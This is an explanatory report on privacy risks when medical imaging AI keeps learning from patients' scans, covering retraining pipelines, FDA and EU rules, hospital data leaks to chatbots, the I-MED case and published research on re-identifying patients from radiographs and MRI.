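# Privacy Risks of Medical AI That Keeps Learning from Patients' Images, and the Defences Proposed

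## How a medical AI system in use learns from its patients

Continual learning means repeatedly retraining an AI model on new data after its first release. In medicine, these models mostly analyse images, for tasks such as marking suspected tumours on an MRI scan or measuring the position of a breathing tube on a chest radiograph. Developers first train them on large collections of images that experts have labelled. Most products don't change after release, but some do, and their new training data can include scans and questions from the patients they serve, as well as clinicians' corrections to the software's results.

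When a medical AI system learns from a patient's scan, the scan helps to shape a product that other people use. Someone who studies that product closely may be able to reconstruct the scan, or at least work out that the patient's data was used in training. Researchers have proposed several protections: removing identifying information from the images (anonymisation), keeping images at each hospital and sending only model updates to a coordinator (federated learning), and mathematically limiting how much one patient's data can change a model (differential privacy). Most experiments on these attacks used models that researchers had trained once, on research datasets. There is much less evidence from systems that keep learning in hospitals.

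A hypothetical patient has a normal chest radiograph in January, before a minor operation. The company that supplies her hospital's AI software retrains its model every month, and her radiograph goes into that month's update set, the new images and labels the company uses to make the next version. In June she comes back with a fever and a cough, and the hospital runs her new radiograph through a model that the company has already trained on her January one.

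### What training changes

A model of this kind is a long calculation that turns the brightness values of an image into a few numbers. Its parameters, often millions of them, are the adjustable numbers that determine how the calculation treats any image. For the January radiograph, the output might be confidence scores of 0.04 for pneumonia and 0.01 for a collapsed lung. Although these scores look like probabilities, a model that gives a score of 0.9 is not necessarily right nine times in ten.

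During training, a program compares the model's scores with experts' labels and calculates which way and how far to move each parameter to reduce the error. This set of directions and sizes is called the gradient. The program uses it to adjust the parameters slightly, then repeats the process with new batches of images many thousands of times.

Partway through its calculation, the model reduces the image to a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Images in which the model detects similar features have similar embeddings. These features can include the shape of a ribcage as well as signs of disease.

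Ideally the parameters would capture only what pneumonia looks like across thousands of people, but in practice they also retain traces of single records. Suppose the January radiograph scores 0.04 on a model that trained on it, and would have scored 0.11 if the same model had been trained without it. This difference is memorisation, a change in the model's output on a record caused by training on that record. Memorisation does not require the parameters to contain a copy of the image.

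Researchers use the AUC to grade both medical models and attacks on them. It is the chance that a test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In *Pre-deployment assessment of an AI model to assist radiologists*, White, Demirer and colleagues (2022) reported an AUC of at least 0.98 for sorting small chest implants by their safety in an MRI scanner, which means the model almost always ranked such pairs correctly. When an attacker tests who was in the training data, an AUC of 0.5 is best for patients because the attacker is then only guessing.

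### From a scan to a new version

A group at Ohio State University published an unusually concrete plan for the whole cycle. Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating AI into radiology workflow*, start from an ordinary radiology department, where a router receives images from the scanners and forwards them to two archives. Radiologists work from the picture archiving and communication system, or PACS; other doctors open images from the second archive through the patient's record. The group then adds AI in stages. At first the model's results go to a separate research archive, away from the medical record. Next they enter the record itself, but the model stays fixed. The last stage adds a training server, a store for annotations and a viewer in which radiologists can change what the model has marked. From then on the cycle runs like this:

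1. A technologist scans the patient, and the router sends the images to the archives and to the AI system.
2. The AI system runs the current model and saves its marks in the annotation store. In the group's own application, the marks are the centres of suspected brain metastases, tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body.
3. A radiologist opens the viewer with a button in the PACS, sees the marks over the images, and adds, edits or deletes them.
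4. The viewer saves the corrected marks to the annotation store.
5. At set intervals the training server collects new images from the PACS and their marks from the annotation store, and retrains the model.
6. The updated model replaces the old one and processes every later scan, and earlier ones on request. Each result carries a tag with the model's version, linked to the date of its creation.

The review in step 3 is optional, so the store can hold both unchecked marks and marks that a specialist has corrected. The cycle also leaves traces of a scan in more places: two archives, the AI system, the training server and finally the parameters, which do not change when the file is deleted from an archive.

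Dikici and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory, using past scans to simulate deployment. They trained the model on 93 examinations, then 155, then 217. With the model set to catch 90% of true metastases, false marks fell from 14.2 per patient to 9.78 and then to 9.12. Each step added 62 examinations, but the first brought most of the gain. These figures come from cross-validation, in which the group trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth in rotation. Hill (2024), in *AI in imaging*, cites a systematic review in which studies that tested on independent data reported much lower accuracy than studies that relied on cross-validation, so another hospital should not count on the same figures. The 217 examinations came from only 158 patients, a detail that matters more for privacy than for accuracy. Patients who return for another scan, like the woman in June,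 are common in such a collection.

In step 5, the developer must choose how much old data to reuse. If the server trained only on the newest images, the parameters would shift to fit them and accuracy on older kinds of case could drop, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is a replay buffer, a set of old training examples that the developer keeps and mixes into each later update. Other methods do not need stored images. Some, for instance, penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier cases. The Ohio State simulation kept all the old data, so each larger dataset included the patients from the smaller one. A buffer helps maintain accuracy, but the January radiograph may then be used for training again in February, March, April and May, and somebody has to store the file for as long as it is in use.

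### Why anyone retrains

The most basic reason to retrain a model is that it meets cases it was not trained to recognise, which happened to White and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic before their model entered service. The model recognised nine types of small implant, such as leadless pacemakers, on chest radiographs, so that staff would know about them before putting a patient into an MRI scanner. During a simulated real-world trial, three more types turned up, all heart recorders that had reached the market between April and July 2020. The model could only choose among its original nine types, so it could not identify the new ones correctly. The group retrained it to recognise all twelve. Overall accuracy in naming the type barely changed, from 94.5% in the first trial to 95% in the second, but the retrained model could identify the new recorders.

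Patients and scanners also differ from one hospital to the next. In a review in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) write that a model's performance may fall with new populations, new institutions or new data. An international study in *NEJM AI* measured how much retraining can reduce a model's errors across hospitals. The task was to locate the tip of an endotracheal tube, which carries air from a ventilator into the windpipe, and to measure its distance from the carina, where the windpipe divides. The study covered 2,313 adult patients, most of them from 2021, at 23 hospitals in 12 countries on five continents, according to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025).

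The researchers compared three models against radiologists' measurements. The original, unchanged since development, was off by 16.39 mm on average. Retraining it separately on each hospital's own images cut the error to 12.49 mm. The third model was trained at each hospital in turn, without the images leaving the hospital. Its error was 10.58 mm, about a third less than the original's. Each hospital supplied only about 50 training images.

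This study was retrospective, so it shows what a medical model can do on past images, not what happened to patients in care. "Continual" here means that the model was trained at one hospital after another, rather than over a period of months. Retraining on local data helped, and training on other hospitals' patients as well helped more, which gives developers a good reason to want everyone's data. The images stayed at each hospital, but the model's parameters were passed on, so every hospital after the first received a model trained on other hospitals' patients. Whether anyone could extract information about those patients from the parameters is a separate question.

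### Four arrangements, and what regulators allow

How far any of this concerns a given patient depends on which arrangement her hospital, or her phone, uses.

A **locked model** does not change between formal releases. The manufacturer trains it, freezes it, validates it and submits it to a regulator. Medical software has traditionally worked this way, and it is safest to assume that a product already on the market does too. Hill reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 692 AI-enabled devices by the end of July 2023, more than three quarters of them for radiology. In January 2024 he judged that models which retrain themselves in use were at a much earlier stage. If a locked model is only used to analyse the January radiograph, its parameters cannot reveal the image, although the stored file still can.

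With **periodic retraining by the vendor**, the company gathers new data, retrains the model, and sends one new version to all its customers. Every significant change used to require a new application to FDA. A December 2022 law exempted changes made under a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device and FDA authorises in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA considers retraining suitable for such a plan, for example, if the new data come from the same intended population and the type of input stays the same. The plans are optional, and the guidance is not binding. The version now in force is the final guidance that FDA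 issued under the same title in August 2025.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, uses a hypothetical company to show which changes need a new application. The company has a plan to make its cancer-imaging software faster by retraining it. It collects images as the plan prescribes, makes the software 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, and may release the new version without asking the FDA again. It needs a new application to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan did not include that change.

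Around 107 devices had authorised plans, according to an undated item in Medtech Insight's *International Regulators Issue Final Cybersecurity Guidance*. This figure may include devices that do not learn from their patients, because a plan may cover only compatibility with new scanners. The item's example is a system for managing pathology images.

**Local adaptation** changes the model at one hospital to suit its scanners and patients. The Ohio State design works this way, and so did the separately retrained models in the tube study, though both were tested on past images. The FDA allows manufacturers to propose local changes if they explain which local conditions justify them. Local adaptation reduces privacy risk because fewer people use the adapted model, but it also adds risk because the update set is small and everyone knows which hospital the patients came from.

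Either kind of retraining can involve people at each step or run automatically. FDA uses "continuous learning" only for the automatic kind, so the term is narrower than continual learning as defined above. FDA has said it will consider plans for automatic changes, and it suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. It also wants to know how often a model will change, which could be once a year or continuously. Medical device regulators from different countries coordinate their rules through a forum called IMDRF. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) draws the same distinctions between automatic and manual changes and between global and local ones, but warns that some jurisdictions may not accept these plans at all.

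Under such a plan, a new version must meet performance criteria meant to show that the device still works safely. A version could meet these criteria and still reveal that a particular woman's radiograph was in the January update set.

The **consumer chatbot** mostly falls outside these arrangements. Someone photographs a radiograph, uploads it and asks what it shows. Depending on its terms and the user's settings, the company may train later models on the conversation. No radiologist checks the answer, and the only correction may be the user replying that it was wrong. US law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot may not count as one. The rules for generative AI that does count are still being developed. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess such devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

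### Who might attack, and what they can see

An attacker who copies the hospital's archive gets the images without needing the model. The other attackers have to infer information from the model, and how much they can infer depends on their access to it.

| Access | What the attacker sees | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The result for any image they submit, often with a confidence score | A clinician, a customer, a user of an online tool |
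| Two versions | Old and new outputs for the same image | A hospital that kept its earlier results, or anyone who submits the same image each month |
| The parameters | The entire model, including the embedding and gradient for any image they supply | A vendor's employee, a hospital that runs the model on its own servers, someone who steals the file |
| Training updates | Gradients or parameter changes sent during training | The coordinator of a federated project, sometimes another participant |

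These people may also have other information, and the most useful is often a copy of the January radiograph itself, from a leaked archive or a shared phone. The picture alone may not show where or when she was treated, but a test that places it in one hospital's January update set would show both.

An outsider can use the information given to a system's users to learn when it was updated, and so when to compare two versions. In its webinar, FDA recommended that labelling describe each change made under a plan, along with the data behind it, and suggested a version history as one way to keep users informed. Clinicians need this information because their software may behave differently from one month to the next.

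The January image could affect the patient's result in June even if nobody attacks the system. The model trained on an image of her chest labelled "healthy". If it memorised enough of her anatomy along with that label, it could give her a lower pneumonia score than a new patient with the same infection.

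## How patients' images are collected, and what has already been exposed

Before the January radiograph is used for training, it is a file that anyone with a copy can open. The leaks that US hospitals reported in autumn 2026 exposed patients' records directly, when staff put them into AI tools that their employers had not approved. No report on these cases describes an attack on a trained model.

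### What the file carries

Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, short for Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine. A DICOM file holds the pixels and a header, a long list of labelled fields that scanners and archives fill in so that the image ends up in the right patient's record. Each field has a numeric tag. Part of the header of the January radiograph might look like this:

| Tag | Field | Content |
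|---|---|---|
| 0010,0010 | Patient's name | Her full name |
| 0010,0030 | Patient's birth date | Day, month and year |
| 0010,0020 | Patient ID | Usually the hospital's medical record number |
| 0008,0050 | Accession number | The radiology department's number for this examination |
| 0008,0020 | Study date | The day of the radiograph |
| 0008,0090 | Referring physician's name | Her surgeon |
| 0008,0080 | Institution name | The hospital |
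| 0018,1000 | Device serial number | The X-ray machine |
| 0020,000D | Study instance UID | A number that no other study in the world should share |

A patient's name and birth date identify her to almost anybody. The accession number means nothing to a stranger, but a hospital employee can type it into the archive and open her record. The study instance UID normally stays the same in every copy of a study, so someone can use it to match her entries across two datasets that contain no names, unless whoever prepared the data replaced it. Headers also have free-text fields for comments, and manufacturers add private fields whose contents they don't always document. Deleting a short list of obvious fields is therefore not enough to protect her identity.

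Some identifying text is part of the image's pixels, and radiologists call this text "burned in". Ultrasound machines often write the patient's name and the date onto the image, and some programs save a screenshot or a scanned paper form as a DICOM file. The DICOM standard includes a field (0028,0301) for recording whether an image contains burned-in text, but equipment does not always fill it in.

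The only marking visible on a digital chest radiograph may be one for left or right. But a photograph of the radiograph on a screen can also capture the patient's name, because viewing software usually displays the patient's details in the corners. The photograph loses the DICOM header, but the phone may add the time and place. Software can remove identifying details from headers and pixels, though not perfectly.

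### Who ends up with a copy

The Ohio State design described earlier put a scan in two archives and on a training server. Copies also leave the hospital when a patient downloads the scan from a portal or takes it home on a disc, or when an AI vendor receives it for analysis or training.

If a patient sends a photograph to a chatbot, the company holds a copy, and its contractors may too. Deleting the photograph from her phone does not delete those copies. In its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), OpenAI says it may share personal data with companies that provide services including hosting, cloud, customer service and safety monitoring. Records that a patient connects electronically can also pass through an intermediary. OpenAI uses a company called b.well to connect to American health care providers, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). Microsoft uses HealthEx, whose network covers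 more than 50,000 US provider organisations, according to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*.

### What has leaked so far

Thefts of stored images predate the current worry about AI. Between April 2019 and January 2020, intruders gained access to images on the PACS server of Northeast Radiology, which works at imaging centres in New York and Connecticut. The company notified 298,532 patients. It reached a settlement with the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) over potential violations of the security rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law.

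The 2026 cases involve fewer people, as far as anyone has counted, but they bring patient data closer to training. People working on radiology AI research at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered patient information into AI tools without permission. This happened between June 10 and 20, and the institution found out on September 6, according to 葉's *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The HIPAA Journal. Stempniak's *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (2026) reports that the information included medical record numbers, radiology accession numbers, dates and times, the names of facilities and clinicians, and clinical details such as diagnoses and treatment plans. It did not include patients' names, addresses or financial details. Neither account gives the number of patients or lists images among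 the data.

Weill Cornell stressed that the data were limited and that it had found no sign of misuse. That reassurance is probably fair with regard to outsiders. But anyone with access to the hospital's systems can use a record number and an accession number together to find a specific patient's examination, so leaving out the names protects patients much better from strangers than from insiders.

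Eleven weeks after the last entry, the institution suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted. A company that retrained every month, like the one in the January radiograph example, would have produced at least two new versions of its model in that time, and deleting the files would not have changed them. It is not publicly known whether anyone trained a lasting model on the Weill Cornell data. Stempniak reports that the tools processed the data "using machine learning", which could mean training a model or running an existing one.

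In Washington State, an employee of the Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility used a personal ChatGPT account several times to draft case summaries. The uploads included names, diagnoses and medication. The state wrote to the families of 12 patients, and a similar incident affected four patients at Western State Hospital, 葉 reports. These incidents are serious even though few patients were affected. Lake Burien treats young people with serious mental health problems, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Scathing report criticizes care at Burien youth mental health center*, and a named psychiatric summary is about as sensitive as a medical record gets. Both facilities told the employees involved to delete everything they had uploaded before closing their accounts.

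The largest of these cases with a known count was at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, reported that the hospital was offering credit monitoring to patients after a worker used an unapproved AI tool. The worker uploaded a spreadsheet on admissions and treatment between May and September 2026, with names, record numbers and medication, according to an unsigned local news item, *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026). The hospital had the employee delete the conversation and asked the AI company to delete the data, but it is unclear how much the company kept.

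None of these institutions is known to have leaked an image to a chatbot. Nothing published shows that any of the data was used to train a model, but nothing rules it out. For the Washington uploads, it depends partly on a personal ChatGPT account setting that OpenAI switches on by default. There are probably other cases that aren't known. In survey figures from The HIPAA Journal that 葉 cites, 40% of hospital employees had come across colleagues using unauthorised AI tools, and 20% admitted using one themselves.

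### The Australian scans that trained a commercial model

I-MED Radiology Network, Australia's biggest imaging provider, has 250 clinics and performs over six million procedures a year. From April 2020 to January 2022, it supplied patients' scans and their written reports on a large scale to Annalise.ai, then a joint venture between I-MED and the AI company Harrison.ai, for training AI. It did not tell the patients or ask for their consent. After press coverage in September 2024, the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), made inquiries and published the results in July 2025.

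OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED* gives the total as "less than 30 million patient studies", with a similar volume of reports. A study is one complete imaging session and can contain many images. I-MED's clinics would need about five years to perform 30 million studies, so if the true number is close to that, the data must go back well before 2020. The software's chest X-ray tool was trained on more than 800,000 images, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*. That is a small part of what I-MED may have handed over, though the rest could have been used for other products.

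Australia's privacy principles applied to these records only if they were still personal information. In that case, I-MED needed consent or an exception before sharing them for a new purpose. I-MED argued that it had removed enough identifying detail that the principles did not apply, and the OAIC described how I-MED had removed it.

I-MED separated the data from its main records and scanned it with text recognition software. It then replaced patient numbers, names, addresses and phone numbers with hashes, which are codes that a formula computes from the original. The formula always gives the same code for the same input, so a developer can see that two scans belong to one patient without seeing who the patient is. But somebody who knows the formula can run every possible phone number through it and look for a match, unless the formula includes a secret value. OAIC does not specify whether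 I-MED used one.

I-MED replaced dates with random ones within a set number of years. It also merged unusual values into broad groups, so that a very old patient, for instance, would not stand out, and redacted text in the images and around their edges. Its contract barred Annalise.ai from making patients identifiable or passing the data on, and required it to store the data securely.

Annalise.ai still found personal details in a very small number of cases and reported them to I-MED, and the companies deleted or de-identified the material. The OAIC treated these as minor incidents, which seems reasonable. But at 30 million studies, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would leave 300 studies with identifying details, and the developer can only report the ones it notices.

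The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, concluded that I-MED had de-identified the data sufficiently and took no action, though she accepted that some risk of re-identification remained. Under Australian law, the test is whether a person is reasonably identifiable in the circumstances, considering the cost, difficulty and likelihood of identifying them. Re-identification can therefore be technically possible but too impractical to meet the test.

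I-MED has welcomed the outcome in *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai*, but the finding is limited. OAIC noted in its *Statement on closure of preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise* that it had not opened an investigation or compelled any documents, and that it was not endorsing I-MED's practices. Its staff examined samples that the two companies had provided. Its published reasons cover text and data fields, but not whether someone could match the anatomy in one scan to another scan of the same person, or whether the finished model could reveal anything about the patients whose scans were used to train it.

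### What the chatbots promise

Many people now hand over their health information themselves. OpenAI estimated in January 2026 that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July its figure was 300 million, according to Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected*. These figures are worldwide and cover health questions of any kind, most of which surely involve no scan.

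The best-known surveys of Americans' use of AI for health and their worries about it are getting old. In a 2024 KFF poll, about one in six adults said they used AI chatbots at least once a month for health information. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 37% of adults expected AI in medicine to make patients' records less secure, and 22% expected it to make them more secure. *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports from a more recent survey that concern about health data has been growing since.

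OpenAI has changed its terms for health conversations within a year. When it introduced ChatGPT Health to a small group in January, it promised, "Conversations in Health are not used to train our foundation models." It released a redesigned version, Health in ChatGPT, widely in the US in July. Under the notice dated November 19, OpenAI still does not train its foundation models on records that users sync from a hospital or a health app. But it may use conversations that refer to those records, and content derived from them, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

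Suppose the woman with the January radiograph connects her hospital account and asks ChatGPT what a phrase in the radiologist's report means. OpenAI may not use the synced report for training, but it can use the conversation, in which she or the chatbot may quote the same report, unless she has turned off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". The setting is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. If she instead uploads a photograph of the radiograph to an ordinary chat without connecting her account, the image is not synced data, so the same setting presumably governs it.

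Even with the setting off, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation if she later clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer. A thumbs-down on a wrong reading of a scan is valuable to a developer for the same reason a radiologist's correction is. Users who want to avoid this can choose a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not train on but may keep for up to 30 days.

OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects the source, according to its help page, *Health in ChatGPT*. Any data already in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation.

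Microsoft promises more about training. It does not train AI models on anything people share with Copilot Health, a preview service for adult Microsoft 365 subscribers in the US. It keeps health conversations for 18 months by default, although users can delete them earlier, and it does not store connected records in the service. The terms for the ordinary Copilot chatbot are looser. Microsoft keeps an uploaded file for up to 18 months and never trains its Copilot models on it, but it treats the conversation about the file like any other, so the user's choice determines whether it can be used for training. A description of the January radiograph in that conversation could therefore be used for training.

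Anthropic launched health connections for its Claude chatbot in January 2026, for paying US users who opt in. The company does not train on the connected health data, according to MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026). Users choose whether the company may train on their ordinary conversations. Under Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, the company keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not, and it leaves deleted conversations out of future training. Five years is long enough to train many successive models, so a user who gives permission once could have the same conversation used to train several of them.

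### When HIPAA protects an upload

These are all company promises, which the companies can revise. Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the data, though Americans often assume that a law backs these promises because the data are medical. HIPAA covers health plans, clearing houses that process insurance claims, most health care providers, and the business associates that handle patient data on their behalf. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that the US has no general privacy law, so outside HIPAA each company largely sets its own rules.

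The same radiograph can therefore gain or lose HIPAA protection as it moves. HIPAA covers it in the hospital's archive and when the hospital sends it to an AI vendor for analysis, because the vendor is then a business associate and must sign an agreement limiting what it may do with the image. If the patient downloads the image and uploads it to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally does not cover that copy. OpenAI does not offer a business associate agreement for Health in ChatGPT, and Microsoft says HIPAA does not apply to most consumer wellness products.

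Unlike a patient, a clinician who uploads the image to the same chatbot has duties under HIPAA, even if the chatbot company has none. Because of these duties, the Washington and Baltimore uploads led to letters to patients or families, while a patient's own upload would not. *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Liability* (2026), an article in an emergency medicine journal, discusses a case in which an emergency physician inadvertently breaches the law by using a public AI tool. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, which supports HIPAA compliance, and by default the company does not use that product's content for training.

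State laws can still apply to uploads that fall outside HIPAA. Washington and Nevada have statutes on consumer health data, and OpenAI's notice includes the disclosures those laws require. In January, Anthropic added a similar policy for users who connect health apps in states with such laws.

For training, the most important part of HIPAA is its exemption for de-identified data. Once a hospital or vendor has de-identified data under the rules, HIPAA no longer restricts their use, and no patient has to agree. A hospital can de-identify data in two ways. Under Safe Harbor, it removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not actually know that what remains could identify someone. The list includes names, most locations smaller than a state, every part of a date except the year, medical record numbers, device serial numbers, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs "and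 any comparable images". Under expert determination, a qualified person judges that the risk of identification is very small and documents why.

Under the Safe Harbor list, the Weill Cornell data were clearly identifiable, whether or not they included names, because they contained record numbers and exact dates. Data fields and text burned into an image are easy to check against the list, but the list does not make clear whether a chest radiograph itself counts as a biometric identifier or as comparable to a photograph of a face. The answer matters if a computer can recognise a patient from the ribs in her radiograph.

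### When European law calls data or a model anonymous

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information as personal if someone can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. It has no checklist like Safe Harbor. The regulation does not cover anonymous information, but replacing a name with a code usually only pseudonymises the data, because somebody still has the key.

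In case C-413/23 P, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether coded data are personal for a recipient without the key. The case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, not from medicine. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The agency kept the key and had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive any data.

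The court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. But the agency could identify them, and its duty to tell them about recipients had to be judged from its own position when it collected the comments. The court was interpreting the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

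A hospital and an AI company can therefore hold the same coded radiograph under different obligations. This also suggests that I-MED's approach would have been harder to justify in Europe. A hospital there that kept the key and planned from the start to share scans with a developer would probably have to tell its patients, even if the developer could not identify any of them.

A company may delete every training image and keep only the model's parameters, which raises the question of whether the model itself holds personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. It rejected, as a general rule, some developers' argument that a model holds no personal data because it contains only numbers, and asked regulators to decide case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only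 if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training data about individuals directly from the model or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

A developer who claims anonymity therefore has to produce evidence. The Board suggests evidence of how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it used training methods that limit what a model can retain, and how the model performed in tests of known attacks, such as membership inference and reconstruction. The opinion guides regulators and does not certify any product. It also concerns a particular model, which continual learning keeps replacing. A vendor might show in January that its chest X-ray software is anonymous, but those tests would not cover February's version, which has learned from different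 patients.

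## Recognising a patient from a scan without a name

Re-identification means linking an unnamed record to the person it came from, or to another record of the same person. Suppose a hospital removes every identifying field from two chest radiographs of the same woman, one taken in January and one in June. Both still show her ribs, collarbones and heart, and software can often use these to match the two images. The matching uses only the images, so an attacker does not need access to any model trained on them. The evidence so far comes from laboratory tests on research datasets and past hospital scans, not from attacks on systems in use.

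### Training a network to compare two chests

A verification network takes two images and produces a score for whether they show the same person. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, built the first one known to work well on chest radiographs. They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Its publisher, the US National Institutes of Health, had replaced the patients' names with numbers and put black boxes over identifying text. The numbers still showed which images came from the same patient, and that was all the researchers needed for training:

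1. They formed about 400,000 pairs of images of the same patient and as many pairs of different patients.
2. The network processed both images of a pair with the same parameters and reduced each to an embedding of 128 numbers.
3. It calculated how far apart the two embeddings were on each of the 128 numbers.
4. A final layer weighted these differences and combined them into a score between 0 and 1.
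5. Training adjusted the parameters to push the score towards 1 for the same patient and towards 0 for different patients.

After training on enough pairs, the network produces an embedding that mostly reflects features that stay the same in one person and differ between people. No patient appeared in both the training pairs and the test pairs, so the network could not succeed by memorising individuals.

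On 100,000 new pairs of scans, half of which paired two scans of the same patient, the network achieved an AUC of 0.9940. It recognised 46,434 of the 50,000 same-patient pairs and wrongly matched 889 of the 50,000 pairs from different patients. It performed much worse with less training data. With 100,000 training pairs, the AUC was 0.861. A company that collects scans from returning patients for years will accumulate many such pairs.

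One version of the network recognised 97% of pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. New disease in the later image made almost no difference, so the network would probably still recognise the woman scanned in January if she had pneumonia in June. Maps of the areas that most influenced the score highlighted the ribs and the outline of the chest.

Packhäuser and colleagues suspected that something other than anatomy might have helped the network, such as noise patterns left by one institution's image processing, so they tested it on two other collections without retraining it. The AUC was 0.9870 on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford, and 0.9763 on a mixed collection of Covid-19 radiographs. Some of the Covid-19 images carried arrows or dates that could have made matching easier, but the CheXpert result is hard to explain without anatomy.

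To find a particular person's diagnoses in a collection of unnamed radiographs, an attacker needs a named image of that person, perhaps from a stolen disc. The attacker compares it with every image in the collection and reads the diagnoses attached to any match. Even without a name, the attacker can match images across several datasets to link one patient's records, and the combined details may be enough to identify the patient. Developers can use the same technique to check that no patient appears in both their training data and their test data.

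To search for other images of the same patient, the group trained a second network that only produces embeddings, and ranked images by how far their embeddings were from that of the query image. Among 25,596 test images, the nearest was of the same patient 99.63% of the time. Shrinking the images to 224 pixels on each side reduced this only to 97.56%. In *Patient Reidentification from Chest Radiographs*, Macpherson, Hutchinson and colleagues later extended the approach to more than a million radiographs, and the nearest match was correct 97.6% of the time, according to *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026).

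### Embeddings from models with other purposes

An attacker may not have to train a network, because some foundation models are available for anyone to download. These are large models that developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to many tasks. Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues tested whether the embeddings from such models are enough to find a patient's other images, and then trained a model specifically for the task (*Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*, 2025).

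| Type of image | Foundation-model embeddings | Model trained to re-identify |
|---|---|---|
| Chest radiograph | 25.9% | 63.7% |
| Photograph of the retina | 40.3% | 82.3% |
| Cross-sectional scan of the retina (OCT) | 46.3% | 93.9% |

According to a published reply, near-duplicate images could explain the result. Two photographs of an eye taken seconds apart have the same lighting and angle, so a model can match them without recognising the eye.

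Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, report that objection and run a test that avoids it. They trained a network on 227,004 retinal photographs from a Dutch population study, then tested it on UK Biobank participants who had attended twice. The test set had one photograph of each eye per visit, so the only correct match came from a different visit. The network ranked the correct match first for 97.2% of photographs. This answers the objection for a network trained to recognise people, but not for the figures Nebbia and colleagues got from foundation models alone.

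The best evidence on matching patients' scans using models that weren't trained to identify people now comes from brain MRI. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) considered a hospital that releases embeddings but keeps the scans private. An attacker has other scans, some of them of the same patients, runs them through the same public model and compares the embeddings. The researchers tested five such models. With the most revealing one, the nearest embedding belonged to the same person up to 99% of the time in a dataset of 69 people, and more than 90% of the time in one of 150. They had removed repeat scans from the same session in the smaller dataset, so those could not have inflated the result. But both datasets were small, and everyone in them had at least one other scan that could be matched.

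This matters for continual learning because a developer might store embeddings instead of images in its replay buffer and describe the buffer as anonymous. Bajar and colleagues cite 2026 European Data Protection Board guidelines that set three criteria for anonymity: nobody can isolate one person's record, link records of the same person, or infer further information about them. Embeddings as easy to match as these would have trouble meeting the criterion on linking records, even if they never revealed a name.

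### One slice of a head

Heinrich (2026), in *Automatic Personal Identification Using a Single MRI Slice*, identified people from one slice of a scan without using a trained network. His software finds distinctive points in a slice, such as corners and edges, describes the surroundings of each point in numbers, and counts how many points match between two slices. He wanted a tool for identifying unknown patients and disaster victims, and tested it on head scans that Jena University Hospital took between 2002 and 2025.

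Using one slice through the maxillary sinuses, the air spaces behind the cheeks, the software ranked the right person first among 5,770 candidates in 107 of 112 cases. With slices from four regions, it did so in 110. Heinrich excluded scans from the same day, and some matched scans were taken as much as 14 years apart. One of the two failures was a child scanned at 10 and again at 17, whose skull had presumably changed. He tested one examination further, and matching still worked after software had removed the face, which is one of several ways to alter an image to hide identity.

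All the scans came from one hospital and one manufacturer's machines. The database included every person searched for. In a real search, the person may not be in the database, and the top-ranked name is then always wrong.

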